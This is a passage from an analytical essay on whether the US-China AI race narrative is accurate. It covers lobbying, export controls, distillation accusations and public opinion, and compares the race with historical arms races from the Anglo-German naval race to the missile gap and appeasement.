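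This kind of research can show who told the story, when, and what they asked for, but not what the US government would have done without lobbying. American officials had other reasons to restrict technology exports, such as Chinese hacking and the growth of China's armed forces. Companies have also failed to get the chip policies they wanted, at least partly because they wanted different things. The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funded some of the think tanks that Transformer describes as shaping Biden's chip policy. Transformer criticises them anyway, which counts somewhat in its favour.

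*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) uses thematic analysis to identify recurring ideas in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. One of these is "AI nationalism", which ties American values to the unrestricted development of AI and treats hostility between countries as a given. Industry witnesses made this connection, and several senators then adopted it. However, senators choose their witnesses and know roughly what they will say, so a senator who already distrusted China might have invited an executive to confirm that view.

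The story also draws on older ideas about the Chinese. McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, argues that talk of an AI arms race contains anti-Chinese racial rhetoric and the idea of a "clash of civilizations". The title refers to the "yellow peril", a fear widespread in the West around 1900 that East Asians would overrun it. The phrase "clash of civilizations" comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who predicted in the 1990s that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between civilisations. An image like this is harder to correct than a judgement about a government, because it is based on people being Chinese, which no change in policy can alter.

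In *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, Povolny (2025) finds clash-of-civilizations language in the American reaction to R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Palantir's chief technology officer told investors that "we are at war with China", and other commentators worried that Beijing would set the world's cultural norms. Povolny accepts that models can carry their makers' values, as when R1 declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

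Not all hostile language about China is racial. OpenAI's warning about "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" names the Chinese Communist Party, and someone could say the same of any one-party state. A fair test is whether the speaker would drop the objection if China became a democracy, but it is hard to apply because speakers often do not make clear whether "China" or "the Chinese" means the party, the companies or the people. If Johnston is right that racial thinking worsens the security dilemma, this vagueness is dangerous in itself, but neither he nor McInerney can show how much racial thinking has affected American policy.

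### An interested speaker can still be right

The AI race may be real even though AI companies profit from talk of it. Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian who does not work for an AI company, describes two races that are barely under control in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that the rivalry is already reinforcing itself, because tougher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan. On that view, the race would be real by now even if its promoters had exaggerated it at the start.

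Some of the promoters also seem to believe what they say. Werner noticed that the leading AI companies and their investors shifted over about two years from talking about benefits for all humanity to talking about a contest with China. She attributes this partly to their wanting public money and light regulation. But AI had also improved quickly, which would make an honest person worry more about a rival getting it. She finds that the early writings of Amodei and Altman show a deep conviction that AI is winner-take-all, and she herself thinks AI is too powerful for rivals to have the advantage.

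The people who build AI may be the first to know how powerful it will be, so ignoring them would be foolish. But outsiders can't easily check their claims. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry to groups that, in past rivalries, had special access to information, profited from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats.

A speaker's motives are a reason to check a claim like the one Alexandr Wang made when he was head of Scale AI. He told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Whether that was true depends on whose spending he counted, and the figure would be hard to defend if it included private companies. China's Zhipu AI had raised a total of about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

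Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. Amodei's call to slow down could cost Anthropic money, so it is better evidence of what he believes than his support for chip controls, which hurt his Chinese competitors. The Internet Governance Project had complained in August that Anthropic's position was incoherent, because limiting AI worldwide would require the cooperation of the country Anthropic wanted to deprive of chips. The two aims are in tension but not strictly contradictory, since Amodei may think China would be more willing to negotiate if it were behind.

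### The same process in China

Chinese officials tell a different story, in which the United States is trying to stop China from rising. In February 2023 the foreign ministry accused Washington, in *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, of using monopoly and suppression to keep its hold on technology. Xi complained of containment the following month, and in April 2025 he told the party leadership that China should rely on itself in AI. Whatever their purpose, the US chip controls make this story easy to believe.

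China's leaders often do not name their rival. When Premier Li Qiang presented his government's vision for AI in July 2025, he did not mention the United States, according to International Intrigue. The British International Studies Association (BISA) describes a study of how the United States, China and the EU portray themselves and others in relation to AI, based on 81 of their documents from 2016 to mid-2023. All three present AI as a technology that will transform economies and relations between states. The American and Chinese documents point towards a sharper contest for leadership, with the EU closer to a bystander. However, official documents show how a government wants to appear, and the study ends before DeepSeek's success and the Trump administration's plan.

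Some Chinese organisations also gain from the rivalry. In May 2024 the Chinese government announced a $47.5 billion fund for the chip industry, and it has updated its tax incentives to encourage research. Chinese chipmakers benefit from both, and they gain customers whenever either the American or the Chinese government keeps Nvidia out of China. Chinese AI companies, which need the best chips they can get, presumably see this differently, much as Anthropic and Nvidia disagree in the United States. The Communist Party can blame foreign suppression when the economy struggles and take credit when a company succeeds despite it. Povolny thinks the party was eager to use DeepSeek this way.

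Promoters of the story are harder to trace in China, because companies there do not run public campaigns against the government's policies or testify to a committee of opposing politicians. A researcher who counted only public lobbying would find far more of it in the United States, even if Chinese companies lobbied just as much in private. Promotion of the race may therefore be less one-sided than it appears.

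American rhetoric also affects arguments inside China. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant in one of her meetings said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it suggests how the story of a race could become true. If Chinese officials who favour caution lose the argument, the policy that follows could give Americans better evidence of a race.

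### What the public believes

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a June 2018 test of arms-race messages on 2,000 American adults. All participants were told that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some read nothing more, while others also read a short article that urged the United States to stay ahead, warned of the dangers of an arms race, or appealed to the common good of humanity.

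Participants then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if it had to give up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The call to stay ahead and the appeal to humanity made little difference, but the warning about an arms race reduced support for military investment.

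The call to stay ahead may have failed because even the comparison group had just read that a race was beginning. The experiment therefore tested what different arguments add to the story, and it can't show how the story affects people hearing it for the first time. It also took place before ChatGPT and the chip controls.

In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt that wants the United States to win the technology competition, so the sponsor had little reason to encourage this answer. But the choice was between safety and speed in general, and some people might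 have answered differently if told that slower development would put China ahead.

These surveys cover only Americans. A Chinese poll would be harder to interpret, because people may not want to tell a stranger that they disagree with national policy. In the United States, by September 2026, voters in both parties were complaining about the effects of data centres on farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. The Associated Press found Republicans as well as Democrats distancing themselves from the projects, while Trump continued to support them and to say that the country had to win.

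## How accurate the American and Chinese images of each other are

Americans who hold a hostile image of China tend to believe that it is racing to build superintelligence, that it steals technology it cannot build, that it would use a lead to dominate other countries, and that it would cheat on any agreement. The corresponding Chinese image is that the United States wants permanent supremacy, that its AI companies are arms of the state, and that its talk of safety is a pretext for holding China back. The evidence for some of these beliefs is much stronger than for others.

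A government's plans, purchases and laws are better evidence of what it wants than the quality of its country's AI models is. But even these show little about what the American or Chinese government would want if it had a decisive lead in AI, because neither has ever had one.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China's leaders do want to be ahead in AI. A month before China's national AI plan came out, Kania (2017) concluded in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that they hoped to surpass the United States. The plan called for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", meaning the ability to handle tasks it was not trained for. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) takes this to mean that general intelligence was a core research target. But AI researchers almost everywhere want systems that generalise better, and a government can pay for such research without racing to superintelligence.

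Some Chinese companies fit the American image better than their government does. Alibaba openly aims to build AI that exceeds human ability, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that Beijing is racing, acknowledge an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

The Chinese government's plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy called AI Plus, which replaced the 2017 targets and envisions an "intelligent economy" by 2035, according to the website Meta-Guide. The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 gives AI more attention than the previous one and calls for carrying out AI Plus in full, building a national computing network and using AI in scientific research. A scholar interviewed by the Harvard Kennedy School suggests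 that the decisive contest may be over who spreads AI through the economy faster, and thinks China has institutions for this that the United States lacks. A government that agreed with him would compete hard but would have no particular reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

A secret programme would not appear in a published plan, but Rendall and colleagues answer that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared in AI. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, which would be unusual for a secret state programme like the Manhattan Project.

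Beijing would also need enough computing power for a race to superintelligence. When the United States restricted chip sales in 2022, an analyst quoted by Kot predicted that Chinese companies were "basically going back to the Stone Age". DeepSeek's R1 proved him wrong a little over two years later. But Chinese companies still rent so many American chips in other countries that Washington has written a rule against it, so they presumably cannot get all they need at home. Chinese state spending on AI is hard to estimate. On the public evidence, China wants to lead in AI, mainly for its economy and armed forces, and a state-directed race to superintelligence is possible but unproven.

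### Copying and spying

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, Just Security reports. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered Anthropic's accusation.

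The accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also wants tighter chip controls, and outsiders can't inspect its records. But OpenAI made a similar complaint, and it would be strange for Anthropic to invent figures it might later have to prove in court.

If the accounts were fake, the companies deceived Anthropic. It is less clear whether they stole anything, and Fortune (2026) compared the accusation with standard practice in the industry. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method, which developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about permission, because Anthropic does not allow companies in China to use Claude. A Chinese laboratory that wanted even a modest amount of data from Claude would therefore have had to break the rules.

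Just Security concludes that the efficiency of Chinese models "did not rest on engineering alone", but that doesn't mean it rested on copying alone. All three companies had models among the top 15 on one widely used leaderboard, and a laboratory needs skilled engineers to get that far, even if it can learn from another model's answers. "Steals what it cannot build" is therefore an inaccurate description of companies that seem able to both build and copy. The accusations also don't show that the Chinese government ordered the copying.

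The evidence against the Chinese state comes from espionage, which the United States also conducts against China. In February 2024 three American agencies accused hackers sponsored by the Chinese state of breaking into American critical infrastructure and keeping their access to it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world, and had succeeded in a few cases. Both attributions come from Americans, but together they are a good reason to expect more Chinese hacking. They are weaker evidence that China depends on theft for its AI, because the hackers in the 2025 case used Claude to spy on others rather than stealing the model.

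The Jamestown Foundation says that Chinese firms could also be getting banned chips smuggled through Singapore. Singapore denies it, and DeepSeek denies training its models on illegally imported chips.

### What the Chinese military wants

Xi's reports to the last two Communist Party congresses called for the armed forces to develop "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for war in which AI plays a central part. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes how the military draws on civilian AI to outmatch its rivals in a future war. Private companies, rather than state-owned ones, have been the military's main suppliers of DeepSeek-based tools, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

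*China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that China's military is interested in systems that would process vast amounts of public information and advise on strategy. It also finds that the military appears ready to expand surveillance and to spread deepfakes (convincing fake recordings) more systematically.

Chinese patents, tenders and papers on military AI show what officers want rather than what they have. In November 2024 the Chinese military invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters, which reviewed these documents, could not establish whether anyone had supplied the robots, according to a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025). It also found work on analysing satellite and drone images quickly, which any modern army would want.

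China is preparing to use AI in war, quite possibly against the United States. These preparations are a serious threat to Taiwan and to the American forces that might defend it, but they fall well short of a plan to rule other countries through superintelligence.

Drexel argues in *Promethean Rivalry* that the Chinese government has built a large market for AI tools of authoritarian control at home and increasingly sells them abroad. This is relevant to the fear of Chinese domination, since a government that uses AI to control its own citizens may have few scruples about using it on foreigners. But selling surveillance equipment to a willing government is different from conquering it, and Drexel notes that American companies often accommodate such governments and sometimes support them.

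### American aims and the chip controls

Chinese officials can easily find evidence that the United States wants supremacy, because the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance". Some of the president's advisers mean market share by this, but a Chinese planner would be careless to assume that it means nothing more.

The chip controls are the strongest evidence for the Chinese image. When they began on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department justified them on military grounds, saying that China's armed forces used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in 2023 that the controls were not designed to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. But Gregory Allen, an expert whom Kot quotes, thought they were meant to "choke off China's access to the future of AI".

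Later rules made Allen's description look more accurate. In October 2023 BIS still said its restrictions were needed to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the December 2024 rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, both of which BIS considered a substantial risk to American security.

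In May 2025 BIS went further and announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. It soon softened this to a warning about the risks. According to *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, China's Commerce Ministry complained that Washington was interfering even in how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China. The original announcement is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping American technology out of Chinese weapons.

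That September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. About 1,100 of the 3,400 names on the list were already Chinese, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*.

The rule of 16 November 2026 on renting chips abroad has a plausible security purpose. Forbidding a company to buy a chip is pointless if it can use the same chip over the internet, and BIS said that its existing restrictions must not "be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and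 officials will consider most applications case by case, according to The National Law Review.

Beijing's foreign ministry called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The charge of long-arm jurisdiction has some merit. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule governs what companies outside the United States may do with chips they already own, and BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to export rules.

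The American and Chinese interpretations of the controls are largely compatible. If American officials believe that advanced AI will decide future wars, slowing China's AI is a security measure that also holds China back. There is strong evidence that Washington wants to keep China behind at the frontier, but much weaker evidence that it wants to keep China poor or weak in general. Trump let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and The Straits Times reported that at the Shenzhen summit he seemed keen to distinguish the most sophisticated chips from less advanced ones that American companies could still sell.

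The policy is also less unified than a plan for permanent supremacy would be. The Commerce Department said when it announced the November rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The announcement came soon after the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

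Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar quoted by Global Times, attributed the rule to "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles", but described the overall policy as containment. He could be right on both counts, since people who disagree about timing and methods can still share a goal.

### AlphaGo and the idea that companies are arms of the state

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The next year it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world champion, in Wuzhen, China. Chinese censors banned websites from streaming that match live.

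Kania reports that the first match led the Chinese military to hold high-level seminars. Its strategists concluded that AI could help commanders make decisions, and some expected combat to eventually become too fast for humans to follow. Chinese military publications about AI increased significantly afterwards. According to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers regularly treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as part of American state power.

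This was mostly wrong as a description of Google at the time. Google had left the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and hacking, and observers saw the Wuzhen match as part of an effort to win favour and get back in. In 2018 it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested. The Chinese researchers treated a company's product as its government's weapon, much as Americans did when they called DeepSeek's R1 a Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked them in 1957.

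The belief has since become more accurate. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. That is small compared with the companies' other revenue, but the leading American laboratories now work for the armed forces. Patell and Guest add that Washington could buy important capabilities from companies that remained fully independent. A Chinese general may not care much who owns a laboratory if the Pentagon can use its model.

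Companies that work for a government can still oppose its policies. Nvidia lobbied against chip controls for years, and in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace while the US president wanted to keep going. Chinese companies also have their own interests, and local and central governments influence them through investment and cooperation as well as orders. But a Chinese chief executive would find it much harder to contradict Xi in public.

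### Whether safety talk is a pretext

Some Americans who warn about AI risks also want China to have fewer chips, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the warnings are meant to justify chip controls. Drexel reports that some developing countries fear strict safety rules would keep them from making full use of AI, and says China has encouraged this view.

However, the Trump administration has tightened controls while showing little interest in safety, and its rules refer to national security instead. In early 2025, according to Rendall and colleagues, a cost-cutting drive targeted most of the federal employees working on AI for dismissal, including those working on safety. If the administration were using safety as a pretext for the controls, it would presumably have kept the people who could make that pretext convincing.

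Drexel's advice also counts against the suspicion that safety talk is a pretext. He wants the United States to extend its lead over China as far as possible, and he thinks talk of catastrophic risks hinders this by putting off countries that hope AI will make them richer. If safety talk helped the United States against China, someone with his aims would probably recommend it. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 slowed American companies, not Chinese ones. The pretext claim is probably the least accurate part of the Chinese image, although it may be true of particular speakers.

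### Who breaks promises

Americans who expect China to cheat can point to the hacking that reportedly resumed after Xi's 2015 promise. They can also point to the fake accounts, though private companies, not the state, are accused of using them. Drexel writes of China's "diplomatic intransigence" and considers meaningful cooperation unlikely.

Chinese officials make the same complaint about Washington. They said the Huawei announcement of May 2025 seriously undermined the agreement the two sides had just reached at trade talks in Geneva. After the November rule, the Commerce Ministry said the United States had departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*.

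The ministry did not say which commitment the rule broke. When leaders announce a "consensus" without publishing precise terms, each side can remember a promise that the other does not think it made. Each government can then find evidence of the other's bad faith, even if neither has knowingly broken its word. China's record on hacking is a good reason to demand checks on any Chinese promise about AI, but it doesn't show that China would break a promise it could be caught breaking. The American record gives Beijing reason to ask for checks as well.

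### What a government might want once it led

Even if American intelligence somehow proved that China's present leaders had no wish to dominate anyone, Americans could still fear what those leaders, or their successors, would want with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest analyse the reverse problem of how the United States could reassure rivals who fear an American lead.

A government's present behaviour may be a poor guide to how it would act with far greater power. An aggressive government would have every reason to act peacefully until it had that power. Intentions can also change, because new people take office or because the same people want more when more is within reach.

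Their model makes the second difficulty precise. Let p be the chance that a peaceful government turns aggressive once it has a decisive lead, V the harm its rival would then suffer, and c the cost to the rival of a preventive attack. The rival expects to lose pV by waiting and c by attacking, so it waits only if:

p ≤ c/V

If being overpowered would be five times as bad as the conflict, the rival will wait only while it puts the chance of the other side becoming aggressive at 20 per cent or less. Even a rival that completely trusts the present government would then not wait if the next government had a one in four chance of being aggressive.

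In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump had two years left in office, and Xi was 73. A Chinese adviser who fully believed Trump would still have had to worry about what would happen after he left office in 2029.

The model assumes that a decisive lead is possible and that the rival foresees it. Patell and Guest think such a lead may never be possible, and point out that a rival who is unsure whether it is needs less reassurance. But as long as the United States is ahead, the question of how the other side would use a decisive lead is more urgent for Beijing than for Washington, because China is further from reaching one.

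### Whether the American image is making itself true

If Washington treats China as a ruthless competitor in a race, China may become one in response. But this doesn't explain all of the American image, because the Chinese military's interest in AI, China's plan to lead the world in the field and what Kania described in 2017 as an intensified drive for home-grown technology all came before the American chip controls. Analysts disagree about what made AI a Chinese priority in those years, with some emphasising AlphaGo and others earlier American trade restrictions, according to *Artificial intelligence industry in China* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

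The effects of the 2022 controls are hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls began. Kot notes that Chinese technology companies then invested heavily in catching up. They might well have done so without the controls, since companies have reason enough to copy an impressive product that customers want.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that since 2017 Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth, depending on how China saw its technological and economic position. If so, American pressure that makes China feel behind could lead it to regulate its companies more lightly. Americans would probably take that as proof that China was racing.

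Chips are the clearest case of an image becoming true because a government acted on it. American export controls gave Beijing a strong reason to build a chip industry that does not depend on the United States, and it has since invested far more in one. Beijing had wanted such an industry for years, so the controls strengthened an existing aim.

China has also retaliated, banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls. It later suspended the ban until late November 2026. An American who remembered the ban but not the controls would think China had used trade as a weapon without provocation.

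Restrictions also increase the incentive to break them. A Chinese laboratory that can't buy the best chips or access to Claude gains more from smuggling and fake accounts than one that can. This doesn't excuse fraud, and some companies would cheat anyway to save money. But the US government can't treat all such cheating as independent evidence of Chinese character, because its own rules probably caused some of it.

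The belief that China is racing to build superintelligence does not yet seem to have caused it to do so. Beijing issued its AI Plus policy a month after the Trump administration declared a race for global dominance and nearly three years after the export controls began, yet the policy still focuses on using AI in the economy. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief takes hold. Outsiders might not notice such a change for some time, since the Chinese government would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

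China's image of the United States may also be self-fulfilling. Kot argues that Washington gave up on controls aimed at particular users partly because Beijing had tied Chinese companies so closely to the armed forces. Chinese leaders who feared containment thus helped bring about restrictions on the whole country, which they now cite as proof that the United States always wanted to contain China.

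## What earlier arms races show

Nobody can yet be certain how accurate the American and Chinese images of each other are, but for older rivalries historians can compare what governments believed with what their rivals were doing. In the 1940s and 1950s, Americans raced against weapons programmes that their rivals had already cut back. Before 1914 the British were mostly right about a German challenge at sea, but in the 1930s they and the French failed to recognise a far worse German threat.

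### Britain and Germany before 1914

Laws of 1898 and 1900 committed Germany to building a large battle fleet. Its architect, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted two big warships for every three British ones. He expected this to force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power, as the historian Dirk Bönker explains in 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*. Against 60 German battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be sure of winning. Tirpitz did not believe it could pay for or crew so many, according to Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?*

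Britain and Germany each feared a surprise attack by the other. Germans remembered how the British had attacked Copenhagen and eliminated the Danish fleet during the Napoleonic Wars, while the British read best-selling novels about a German invasion. Both fears had some basis. Secret German documents show that Tirpitz was building his fleet against Britain. By his own account, Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to Edward VII that Britain destroy the German fleet in harbour, but the king thought he was mad. In 1909 the British also suspected Germany of secretly speeding up construction. The suspicion was mostly wrong, but it led the government to order eight of the latest battleships in a year when some ministers had wanted four.

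Money decided the naval race between Britain and Germany more than diplomacy did. Germany struggled to raise new taxes, and by 1914 Britain had 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, compared with Germany's 26. Talks in 1912 failed because Britain wanted to keep its lead while spending less, and Tirpitz could block any agreement that allowed this. Many Germans could see that they had lost the race, but their naval leaders would not admit it.

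Some historians doubt that Germany drove British shipbuilding at all. They argue that the navy worried more about France and Russia and used the German scare to get money from the Treasury. Seligmann replies that Japan had destroyed the Russian navy by 1905, and that all of Britain's latest battleships were facing Germany when war broke out. Bönker finds some truth on both sides, since other threats dominated British planning until after 1906 and Germany became a main concern later.

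Historians also disagree about whether the race helped cause the First World War. Bönker thinks it did not cause the decision to fight, but that it left distrust behind and that losing it made German leaders panic about their country's future and take more risks in July 1914. In 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, Eric Dorn Brose gives the race a more direct role, arguing that fear of German sea power drew Britain into the war. Britain's seizure of two battleships it had been building for the Ottoman Empire then helped push the Ottomans onto the German side.

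The build-up on land may have been more dangerous. In June 1914 Russia adopted a plan to enlarge its peacetime army by 45 per cent by 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, wanted war while Germany could still win: "the sooner, the better for us". The German chancellor at the time later admitted that the war had been, in a way, preventive. These men feared what Russia would be able to do in three years, so a Russian promise of peaceful intentions would probably hardly have calmed them.

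### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Some of the scientists who then urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb, including Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, were refugees from Hitler. They knew how good German physics was and had no doubt that Hitler would use such a weapon.

Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, as Haydn Belfield notes in *Are you really in a race?* The Allies did not know this. In November 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved.

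The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first, and he left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its effort. Almost everyone else stayed, some because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work and others because they hoped it would end the war with Japan. Rotblat also recalled hearing the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

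Christian Ruhl, who works for the charity Founders Pledge, objects that Belfield judges the scientists with hindsight. Ruhl argues that they were right to start, given what they knew, because Hitler might have got the bomb first. This is a good defence of starting the project, but it does not cover the months after the discovery in Strasbourg, when the project had a large staff and a nearly finished bomb, and its leaders had a new enemy in mind.

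American officials sometimes underrated their rivals. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the American project, tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. At the time, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States in about half an hour. Two months later it launched Sputnik. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) describes how their forecasts fell. The last estimate in the table comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and the one before it comes from another document the State Department has published.

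| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles by some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |

Even the last figure was too high. Historians now usually say that there were about four.

In 1960 the Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have 50 missiles by mid-1961, while the CIA expected 150 and the Air Force 200, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Air Force ran the American ICBM programme and gained most from a high estimate. But the Army and Navy had reason to prefer a low one, and theirs was still far too high, so budgets can explain the differences between the estimates better than the error they shared.

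The CIA review explains that error better. Analysts could follow Soviet test flights but could not see factories or most possible launch sites, so they decided that a lack of evidence for missiles did not mean a lack of missiles. They also reasoned that Moscow would want a large force by 1961, when American bombers would still be sitting at unprotected bases. They worked out what a capable and hostile government ought to do and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing it. But Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one. They share the blame for the mistake because they hid the real number and boasted of great strength.

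John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The press was reporting that the Soviet Union had hundreds of operational launchers and the United States had none, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. In January 1961 his new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and McNamara's deputy went through the satellite photographs themselves. The Soviet launchers were big enough to spot easily, but Military Wiki reports that they found none. That September the Air Force still maintained that there had been about 50 Soviet launchers in the middle of the year.

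Kennedy's government went on to order about 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after the United States had corrected its estimate of the Soviet arsenal. Ruhl and Belfield argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) that the American rush to build missiles hastened the arrival of ICBMs, which leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Many historians think that Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because the Americans had discovered how few long-range ones he had.

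The fear had some basis, though. The September 1961 estimate also confirmed 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 ICBMs, so the forecasters had arguably just predicted the buildup too early. But by then Moscow had watched the United States build 1,000 of its own, and nobody can know how many the Soviets would have built otherwise.

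### Britain, France and Hitler

After 1918 many people blamed the arms race for the First World War, and the League of Nations worked for disarmament from 1926 to 1935 without success, as Brose recounts. British leaders in the 1930s badly wanted to avoid another spiral, and many believed that Hitler was trying to revise a harsh peace treaty and would be satisfied once Germany had recovered its rights and its neighbouring German-speaking populations. France was more suspicious but unwilling to act without Britain. Hitler had written in the 1920s that he wanted to conquer land in the east, and in November 1937 he told his commanders privately that Germany would have to take this land by force.

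Each concession to Germany was defensible on its own. In 1935 Britain agreed to let Germany have a navy 35 per cent as large as Britain's by tonnage. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, German territory that the peace treaty had barred them from entering. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and many Austrians cheered. At Munich that September, Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia.

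Hitler's gains also built on each other. The Sudetenland contained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, and without them the rest of the country, with its large arms factories, could hardly defend itself. When Hitler occupied Prague in March 1939, he could no longer claim to be uniting Germans. Within weeks Britain and France had promised to defend Poland, but by then Hitler did not take them seriously. That August he told his generals that he had seen at Munich what worms his opponents were. The deterrence model predicts this result when firmness comes too late.

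British officials thought Germany was more reasonable than it was, and they also overestimated its power. In 1937 planners expected German bombers to kill 600,000 people in the first 60 days of a war, but bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the entire war. French commanders likewise overestimated the German force that had entered the Rhineland. The two errors reinforced each other, because a government has strong reason to make a deal with a rival it thinks is both reasonable and very powerful.

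Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argued in 2008 that British leaders understood the danger from Germany fairly well and were buying time to rearm. Britain had far more modern fighters and a better radar network in 1940 than in 1938. But Germany also used the time to arm, and the Czechoslovak army was gone. Neville Chamberlain's letters are also hard to fit into this account. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler was a man who would keep his word.

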